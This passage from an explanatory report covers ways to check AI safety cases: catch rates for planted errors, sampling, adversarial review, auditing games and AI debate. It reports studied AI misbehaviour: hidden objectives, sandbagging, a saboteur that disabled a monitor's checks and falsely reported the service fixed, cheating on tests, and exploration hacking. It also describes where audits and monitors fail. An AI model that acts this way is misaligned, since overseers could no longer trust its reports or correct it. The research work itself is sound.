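An approver who doesn't know their catch rate cannot calculate the limit on the error rate. They can estimate their catch rate by having someone plant known errors in the work before the review. If the reviewer finds 8 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 40%, but with only 20 planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. In the example with 300 clean items, that limit could therefore be anywhere from 1.6% to 5%.

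*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) applies this method to AI reviewers. The researchers planted defects in 47 software design documents and asked AI systems to review them, using a new session for each review. AI judges from three model families decided which defects each review had reported. The researchers also gave the judges descriptions of six sham defects per document, so that they could adjust the results if a judge was too generous and credited a review with finding one. They acknowledge that this adjustment assumes the judges make mistakes at the same rate on the reviewers' own findings, and that testing this directly would require independent human labels.

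Planted errors give the right catch rate only if they are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and they may well be easier. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI systems on human approval concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They suggest an exercise in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. These errors should be harder to find than ones people make up, but they are still limited to what the agent can come up with.

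Hopkins wants organisations to test whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions. A reviewer who has one afternoon for 300 transcripts will probably do worse than one who has a week and knows that someone is measuring their performance. Whoever plants errors for the test also has to remove them all before anyone relies on the work.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

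Two reviewers can estimate how many errors remain, without planting any, by examining the same material separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors and reviewer B finds 30, 20 of which A also found. B found 20 of A's 40 errors, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. B's 30 errors would then be about half of the total, so there are about 60 errors in all. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain.

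The general formula is A's total times B's total, divided by the number in common, which gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 here. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026), which calls it the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. Two reviewers may be too few in practice, since *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four.

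The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find the errors A found than the ones A missed. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the material in the example contains another 40 errors that neither reviewer could recognise. A still finds 40 errors and B finds 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is 100, and 50 errors remain undetected instead of 10.

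The same thing happens to a lesser degree when some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that allow errors to differ in difficulty and reviewers to differ in skill. These models can improve the estimate, but they cannot count errors that no reviewer can see. Two copies of the same AI model are therefore a poor choice of reviewers for this purpose.

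Reviewers with very different skills cause the opposite problem. In a case from *Context Engineering*, the AI tool that had built the work caught almost none of the false citations and arithmetic errors in it, while a separate auditing tool caught almost all of them. The estimate divides by the number of findings two reviewers share, so when that number is close to zero, the estimate is absurdly high. The pair of reviewers that finds the most errors may therefore be a poor choice for estimating how many are left.

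### Where sampling works and where it fails

Sampling suits large sets of similar items, such as test transcripts or graded answers, where a few errors would not change the conclusion. It is also a low-effort way to expose careless work. With 40% of the Nimrod's hazards still open, a reviewer who picked ten at random would have had a better than 99% chance of drawing at least one open hazard.

Spot-checking is a poor way to check a single chain of reasoning. If one step out of 30 is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a one in three chance of including it, and may not recognise the error even then. For example, an argument might use "safe" to mean "refuses harmful requests" in step 4 and "has no harmful goals" in step 19, and each step could look fine to someone who hadn't read the other.

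An approver can't find a missing hazard by sampling the hazards that the safety case lists. The PCAOB similarly warns auditors that they can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones. An auditor can look for purchases that a company has left out of its accounts by sampling its later payments and checking whether the accounts include the matching debts. An approver could likewise sample incidents from the records of earlier models and check whether the new safety case deals with each of them. This works only for hazards that somebody has already recorded.

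A safety case can also be entirely correct but address the wrong question, as the toxin trial would if there were a second route to the toxin.

Finally, there are errors that no reviewer would recognise. Their catch rate, c, is zero, so 3/(n × c) gives no limit however large the sample. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which may reveal to the model that it is being tested. People can spot that mistake once they think to look at file names, but models can pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text. A reviewer might read thousands of well-behaved transcripts without suspecting that the model had noticed any.

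### Tests, interpretability and arguments

Much of the material in an evaluation suite suits sampling. In Anthropic's honesty test for Claude Sonnet 5.5, suppose the AI reviewer had flagged 20 of the 4,100 or so sessions as misleading. A person could regrade 300 of the sessions it passed, because any dishonesty it missed would be among those. If the person would catch every misleading session and finds none, the passed sessions probably include no more than about 40 misleading ones, for a total of at most about 60, or 1.5%. That would support a claim that the model misleads people in fewer than one in 50 such sessions, but not a claim of fewer than one in 1,000.

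The test code, the scaffold and the settings affect every session, so someone should examine them in full. For instance, regrading a sample of sessions would not have exposed the changed default that led to Gray Swan's mislabelled runs. Regrading also does not show whether simulated sessions resemble real use.

Sampling can play a smaller part in checking an interpretability analysis. If researchers have labelled thousands of patterns inside a model by what they seem to represent, a reviewer can test a sample of the labels to see whether each one predicts when its pattern will be active. The results put an upper limit on the share of labels that are wrong, but they don't cover activity that the researchers' method failed to detect.

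The conclusion may also depend on only a few patterns, as in the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested. The reviewer should examine all of them, for instance by checking whether suppressing unrelated patterns increases deception just as much. The catch rate is hard to measure because nobody has a list of correct answers. Researchers can partly make up for this by training a model to have a known hidden behaviour and checking whether the analysis reveals it, but behaviour that arises by accident may be harder to find.

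The approver should read the safety argument from beginning to end. Sampling can help with checking its references. A reviewer can draw 50 of them and check that each source supports the sentence that cites it. METR noticed Anthropic's heavy reliance on a staff survey by following the argument to its evidence. A random draw from all the material behind Anthropic's report would probably have missed that survey. Even a reviewer who drew it could have confirmed that Anthropic had counted the answers correctly without realising how much of the argument depended on them.

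## Adversarial review: having the case attacked before it is approved

The idea of adversarial review is that an approver who can't verify a safety case should give it to capable people whose job is to find what is wrong with it, and sign only if they fail. A building owner who knows nothing about locks can do something similar by paying a good locksmith to try to break in. If the locksmith fails after a week, the owner has some reason to trust the doors.

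Opponents choose which parts of the case to attack, whereas random sampling selects parts by chance. They can also look for what the developer left out, such as a second route to the toxin.

### What makes an attack worth surviving

The approver learns something from a failed attack only if the attackers would probably have found a serious flaw if one existed. That depends partly on their ability. For the toxin case, the attackers need to include a chemist who would think of the second route and someone who knows how a model might hold back during a test.

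It also depends on what the developer lets them use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that a model works with in real use. Their score for how well the tests passed for real work rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The more realistic tests didn't reveal significantly more cheating, but a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

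Attackers also need time. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) describe what safety engineers call "industrial archaeology", in which reviewers have to extract the argument from the documents before they can criticise it. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers faced with that much material may end up commenting on the presentation instead of the argument.

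Independence alone is not enough, as QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod showed. Reviewers should be rewarded for finding flaws that would change the decision. If the developer pays them for every fault, they will probably submit a long list of trivial errors. They should also be able to report a fatal flaw without losing their next contract. The risk of losing it is one difficulty with placing outside assessors inside a laboratory. An AI critic doesn't depend on contracts, but it may miss the same flaws as the AI system that wrote the case if the two share training data.

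### Removing doubts one at a time

Eliminative argumentation is a method for organising such an attack, which John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University set out in 2015. Confidence in a claim grows as people remove reasons to doubt it, much as a doctor becomes surer of a diagnosis by ruling out other diseases. The method distinguishes three kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. In the toxin example, an untrained person might already have used the model to make the toxin.
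- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as chemists marking the procedures against a faulty answer key.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim could be false even if the evidence is correct. The second route to the toxin is one of these.

The method can record progress as a pair of numbers. If reviewers have listed six defeaters and eliminated four, they write 4|6. This isn't a probability of two thirds, because the remaining two might be trivial or fatal. The count also depends on how hard people looked for defeaters. A developer who lists two easy ones and eliminates both can report a perfect 2|2. If an opponent then adds four more, the score falls to 2|6, although the model hasn't changed. A developer working alone therefore has a reason to stop listing defeaters early.

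Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes this kind of challenge part of writing the case. Authors search for defeaters as they go and record each one with its resolution. A defeater can have its own argument and evidence, which others can attack in turn. Suppose a chemist objects that there is a second route to the toxin. The developer might reply that this route requires equipment that untrained people can't get, and the chemist might answer by finding a supplier.

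Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. They accept that some doubts will remain, but they require someone to consciously decide that each one is acceptable and to record that decision. An approver who can't follow the chemistry could still read this record and see who raised the second route, what the developer did about it, and whether the chemist withdrew the objection. The approver would still have to trust that the chemist was competent and hadn't just given up.

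Another proposal is for the approver to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report has cited this idea, although Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. The ministry's rejection is fairly weak evidence against the proposal, because Haddon-Cave's risk case was meant to replace the safety case rather than accompany it as a document written by opponents.

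Feakins and colleagues' point that passing tests is no substitute for safe design in aircraft is a stronger objection to relying only on a case's survival under attack. The building owner has more reason to trust doors the locksmith failed to open if the doors are also made of steel.

### Language models as critics

Skilled human critics are scarce, but a language model can list objections in minutes. Yu and colleagues asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The cases covered a car's lane-keeping system, part of a self-driving system, a drug infusion pump and a messaging server. They were written in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows an argument as a tree of claims, reasoning steps and evidence.

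The models applied four review rules from the notation's standard:

1. Argument comprehension: can the reader trace each claim to its evidence?
2. Well-formedness: is the structure free of errors such as circular arguments and unsupported claims?
3. Expressive sufficiency: is the wording complete and unambiguous?
4. Argument criticism and defeat: are the premises strong enough to support the conclusion, and what would defeat it?

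This produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers scored each from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an overall average of 1.95 when it had step-by-step instructions and a worked example. On the fourth rule, which matters most for attacking a case, its reviews scored 1.1 for informativeness but 3.0 for usefulness, so an approver could easily mistake a clearly explained objection for an important one.

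All four models sometimes invented problems. For example, the infusion pump case had two different claims labelled G3, one with supporting evidence and one without, and Gemini flagged both as lacking evidence. The models also graded the cases, and their agreement was at about the level of chance.

DeepSeek-R1 produced a more promising objection to the self-driving case, which used the same operational test logs to support one claim about design and another about operation. The objection was that the logs might not cover both adequately. This is reasonable, but an engineer would have to check the logs to find out whether it was correct.

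Earlier studies used GPT models to generate defeaters, mostly in the notation of eliminative argumentation. According to Yu and colleagues, those studies also judged the output on qualities such as usefulness and coherence. Such ratings can show that the defeaters are sensible, but not that they include the one that would invalidate the case.

Yu and colleagues concluded that language models can help human reviewers but can't replace them. They had no agreed list of the real flaws in each case, so they couldn't measure how many the models missed. The models they tested are now old. Claude Mythos 5's perceptive criticism of the August Risk Report suggests that newer models can do better, but a single review doesn't show what share of flaws they catch.

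### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in an AI model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can measure how often auditors find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

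People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Winning depended on interpretability tools and a search through the training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

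In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated auditor on a much wider range of flaws. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The auditor, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time just by chatting with the models. The best additional tool, which had another AI model write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

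The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across all tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Access to the models' internal activity helped on some of the easier ones but tended to make results worse on the harder ones. But interpretability had been crucial in Anthropic's game, so the kind of access auditors need probably depends on the flaw.

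Auditors can also find flaws that aren't there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by including harmless models with odd habits. Two of the five models in the game were sandbagging, which means concealing one's abilities, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. The auditors were a team of three or four people from organisations including the UK's AI Security Institute.

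In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly. They wrongly accused all three harmless models and cleared Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, writing that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Tests of Cedar's internal activity had pointed to deception, but the auditors didn't trust the method enough to rely on it.

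The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the auditors realised that it had been underperforming on purpose. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to try the same training on the task where the other sandbagger was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that they would have caught it if they had.

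Auditors did much better in a game at Anthropic in January 2026. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the service was fixed. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, played the auditor without knowing which models were which. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and he identified all five models correctly within two hours.

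The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts usually identified the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An approver who reads only the summary of an automated attack could therefore miss sabotage that the agent found.

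The task was also easier than Taylor and colleagues' game, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### What a clean result is worth

A sceptic might say that "we found no fault" tells the approver nothing, because the attackers may simply be bad at finding faults. Auditing games provide a reply, because they measure how bad. Suppose the approver initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. Let d be the chance that the attackers find the flaw if it exists, and suppose they never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

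0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The numerator is the chance that there is a flaw and the attackers miss it. The denominator adds the chance that there is no flaw. The table applies this formula to the measured success rates.

| Auditor | Success rate (d) | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, Anthropic | 13% | 8.8% |
| Hardest models, average of all tools, Sheshadri and colleagues | 22% | 8.0% |
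| Many agents combined, Anthropic | 42% | 6.1% |
| Best tool, all models, Sheshadri and colleagues | 58% | 4.5% |
| Imaginary auditor | 95% | 0.6% |

A clean result from any of the real auditors in the table would leave the approver with at least nearly half of the original doubt. These figures are somewhat generous to the auditors, because Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor always made ten guesses and could never report that a model was sound. A person would have had to work out which guess, if any, was correct.

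The human teams had a better record, but there were very few of them. All three teams with full access succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 37% under the 5% convention used for spot-checks. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 6.5%.

False alarms weaken the evidence further. If attackers catch a fraction d of flawed cases and wrongly condemn a fraction f of sound ones, a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f). When d and f are equal, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors cleared one of the two sandbaggers and none of the three harmless models, so a clean result was a bad sign. Five models are too few to establish a rate, but the approver needs to know how often attackers condemn sound cases as well as flawed ones.

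Surviving the attack is therefore most useful as evidence when the approver can tolerate some risk. If the approver starts with a 10% probability that the case has a fatal flaw and needs to get below one in a million, the attackers must miss no more than about one fatal flaw in 110,000, even if they never raise a false alarm, and a game with a few dozen models can't establish a miss rate that low.

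### Planted flaws and real ones

These calculations assume that attackers find real flaws as easily as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find. They created theirs through brief extra training on one behaviour, which can leave recognisable traces inside a model. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave less obvious traces.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform without having to think about it. A real model might need to work out when to hold back, and a monitor could catch it doing so in its written reasoning. On the other hand, a real model trying to hide its abilities might resist the training that exposed Cedar. The measured rates could therefore be too low or too high, and an approver can't assume that these errors cancel out.

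Auditors also behave differently when they know they are playing a game, because they expect some of the models to be flawed and may read ordinary mistakes as deliberate. In Taylor and colleagues' game, one harmless model was essentially a copy of the auditors' trusted reference model, padded to look larger. The auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. In a routine release review, where earlier models have usually passed, attackers may instead be too relaxed.

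Some planted flaws do resemble real ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. AuditBench includes a very similar behaviour, in which the model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Interpretability tools gave the automated auditor strong hints about programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and often missed the behaviour. Developers already know to look for this kind of cheating, but they can't plant a flaw that nobody has imagined.

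Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that success in one setting can be a poor guide to another. Bowman's success in the January game was good evidence that the company's audits could catch a model openly sabotaging its work. But the game had not tested how models would behave in cybersecurity evaluations, and by August the company was citing incidents in those evaluations that its internal tests had not caught.

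These games also plant flaws in models, while an approver has to judge an argument. An auditor who is very good at finding secret loyalties might not notice that forty volunteers are a poor substitute for a determined attacker. To measure how well attackers find flaws in an argument, someone would have to plant errors in the safety case itself, for example by deleting a hazard or replacing a strong trial with a weak one, and see whether they object.

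When attackers can't reliably settle a claim, the developer can sometimes replace it with one that is easier to support. Taylor and colleagues found that training sandbaggers on one correct answer to a task restored their full performance on it, even though auditors struggled to tell sandbaggers from harmless models. They recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging instead of relying on detection. The developer could then claim to have measured what the model can do after this training, without showing that it was never holding back. This works only where someone can supply a correct answer. For the toxin, that would mean training a model on a working recipe, which would itself be dangerous.

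## Scalable oversight: AI systems argue and a human judges

An attacker's objection helps an approver only if the approver can tell whether it is right. Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to reduce such disputes to questions a person can settle, usually with help from AI systems. On this view, a person may approve a conclusion without checking all the work behind it if someone has arranged the work so that a few small judgements are enough to settle whether the conclusion is right.

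One approach is to divide the labour. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Amplification automates this by training an AI system to imitate a person who has helpers, using copies of that system as the helpers for harder tasks, and repeating the cycle. Recursive reward modelling is similar, but the helpers assist people in judging a stronger system's work. In the toxin example, one helper might recheck the marks while another looks for alternative routes.

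With both methods, the approver relies on what the helpers report. Debate gives the approver two AI systems with opposite incentives, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### One claim, 1,000 end points

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through a debate game. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither system benefits from letting the other's false statements pass. An approver could also hold a debate about a finished safety case.

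Suppose the case claims that if the model could help an untrained person make the toxin, the evaluation suite would have revealed it. One AI system, Alice, defends the claim, and another, Bob, attacks it. Alice splits the claim into ten subclaims that would together establish it. If she split each of those into ten, and each of the results into ten more, she would have 1,000 subclaims small enough to check directly. But at each level she only has to split the subclaim that Bob disputes.

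| Level | The statement Bob disputes |
|---|---|
| Whole claim | The suite would have revealed the capability. |
| First split | Nothing in the set-up stopped the model from showing its full ability. |
| Second split | Nothing stopped it on task 6, which covers the difficult step. |
| Third split | On task 6, the model always finished its answer before the time limit. |

The judge opens the logs for task 6 and finds that 14 of the 20 runs stop in mid-sentence at the limit, so Bob wins. Checking all 1,000 end points at half an hour each would have taken 500 hours, but the judge had to check only one of them. The judge also has to agree that each split is fair, meaning that the ten subclaims would together establish the claim above them. Bob can dispute that too, for instance by pointing out that none of the subclaims mentions a second route to the toxin. The full tree has 111 splits, three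 of them on the disputed path.

If the logs had shown 20 finished answers, Alice would have won after the judge checked one end point in 1,000. A random check of that size would provide almost no evidence, but Alice's win is stronger evidence because Bob chose the end point and would have chosen a false one if he had known of any. If Bob finds an existing flaw 90% of the time and the judge then rules correctly 80% of the time, the debate exposes 72% of such flaws (0.9 × 0.8).

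Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether an expert's opening move is good, but can watch two experts finish the game and count the score. The comparison works only if defending a false claim is like playing from a weak position. This is their central claim, which they state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

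### The theorem and its assumptions

The 2018 paper also contains a mathematical result about how far debate could expand the range of problems a judge can decide. Computer scientists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if some procedure solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For a problem in NP, a procedure can check a proposed solution within that kind of time limit, although finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long the calculation takes.

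A fast judge working alone can answer questions in P. If an AI system proposes solutions and the judge checks them, they can handle NP. Now let Alice make a statement x about a question q, and let Bob reply with y. If H is the judge's rule, Alice can be sure of winning when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is some x for which the judge accepts Alice's side whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge who will reach the right answer, as long as both debaters play perfectly.

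Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion, and also says how many of them are below 500 million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

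The theorem makes assumptions that an approver can't take for granted. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning argument, that the judge applies a fixed rule without error, and that the question has an exact statement and a definite answer. The question "is this model safe to release?" has neither. The theorem also lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem, while a company has to work with the approvers it has. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

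In the original debate scheme, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps, which can be more than any computer could ever perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces rules under which the honest debater needs only a manageable number, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks Alice's result against that step's two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most about log₂ s + 3 bits, or yes-or-no answers. A million steps need about 23 bits, and a billion need about 33. These figures again assume all-powerful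 debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. They also count bits rather than time, and a judge may need an afternoon to decide whether a single log is normal.

### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest debater may know that an opponent's argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, and the honest debater can't work out which of the answers is false.

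Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that a factor must exist, but no known method finds it quickly. (The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on this.) Bob has to choose a range, and the debate will probably end at a subclaim that is true.

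The same could happen with the evaluation suite. If only one of the 1,000 end points is false and Bob has to guess which, he will reach it in one debate out of 1,000. Letting Bob win whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere would not help, because he could then defeat every sound argument too.

The 2023 rules avoid the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that humans can judge. That gives up much of the benefit of following one path. For the evaluation suite, Alice would have to produce support for all 1,000 end points in advance.

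Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice states her claim, and Bob gives a probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim.
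4. At the last level, a human judges the remaining small claim.

Alice earns points for correctly saying whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she earns more the further off he is. In the middle rounds, Bob also loses points if his new estimates imply a different value from his earlier one.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability near zero and each subclaim a probability of 90%. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low, but since she doesn't know where the flaw is, she will usually pick a true one and gain only a little, because Bob was only ten percentage points off. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point, and then to a tenth of a point, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

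### The condition on Alice's argument

An honest Alice can also lose under these rules. Bob can attack a sound argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, which together make the conclusion look doubtful. To prevent this, Alice needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

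In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is more fragile. If each has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion could be wrong up to 10% of the time, so ρ is 10.

Ignoring constant factors, training needs about ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. The argument about the evaluation suite depends on every subclaim at every level, so the new rules would be no quicker than letting Bob guess. The developer would do better with a redundant argument. If the suite contained ten tests that would each have revealed the capability, and the conclusion held as long as any six had worked, ρ would be 2. Three such levels would need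 about eight debates.

Sound arguments that aren't stable may fail, but the protocol does not need stability to guard against false arguments. An honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, using computing comparable to hers if each claim is split into only a few subclaims. The bound on his computing includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

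The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions. It gives AI systems a reason to answer honestly during training, but it doesn't ensure that the winner of any particular debate is right, which is what an approver with one safety case wants to know. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, which made the main theorem false. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

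### A safety case that relies on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show to rely on this kind of training. They imagine a somewhat superhuman AI agent doing research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

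Their safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. The agent's error rate stays low while the company is using it.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

Debate training is meant to put an upper limit on the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong. Nobody can measure that share, because people can't check the outputs. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an ideal process in which human judges, or models imitating them, examine every possible argument and counterargument, which would be far too much work to carry out. For the evaluation suite, they would have to examine all 1,000 end points and every objection to them. The developer has to argue that this process would find the truth and that debate gives nearly the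 same answers.

The third claim relies on continued training. Debates keep testing the agent's answers and actions during use, and the developer regularly retrains it on the results. For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one in 1,000 of its actions is bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions to succeed. Each run would then have one bad action on average, but the same average could come from 999 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. The developer therefore also needs evidence that bad actions don't cluster. Buhl and colleagues raise the related worry that copies of the agent might coordinate across runs despite the resets.

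The safety case for debate doesn't rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids using a strong argument during training to keep training from reinforcing it. Nobody yet has a robust way to rule this out. For instance, a debater might never mention a certain kind of flaw, and the training results would look as though there were no such flaws to find. The safety case also leaves the evidence for stability blank. Getting good judgements from people will probably be one of the hardest parts. Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates, but shared biases won't.

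The prover-estimator rules also fail to penalise Alice for using a word in different senses in different subclaims. A judge who follows one path might never see both uses, and a spot-check might miss them too.

The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where causing serious harm would take many bad actions. A company's internal use of an isolated research agent may qualify. Publicly releasing a model that might help someone make a toxin probably doesn't, since one correct set of instructions could be enough to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

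### What happens when people judge debates

Irving and colleagues ran the earliest experiment with a very limited judge, an image classifier that had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two AI systems argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could hide pixels but couldn't fake them, which made lying difficult.

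Experiments with written arguments have given mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a story, but Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate did. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the later team attributes the difference to how it ran its debates. Its judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but they couldn't read the story at all. Judges in the earlier study could read it for a limited time.

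Khan and colleagues obtained the best-known positive result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Language models that could read a story debated the answers to questions about it, and could quote passages to judges who couldn't read it. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without it. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could read all the text the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

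More recent studies have focused on people who already hold a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Human judges and all four kinds of AI judge were more accurate with debate. Consultancy is a useful comparison because it resembles ordinary practice, where one side writes the safety case and the approver asks it questions.

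*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 507 human judgements. The questions were about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false answer, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

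| How people decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AI systems debated and one person judged | 41.3% | 57.6% |
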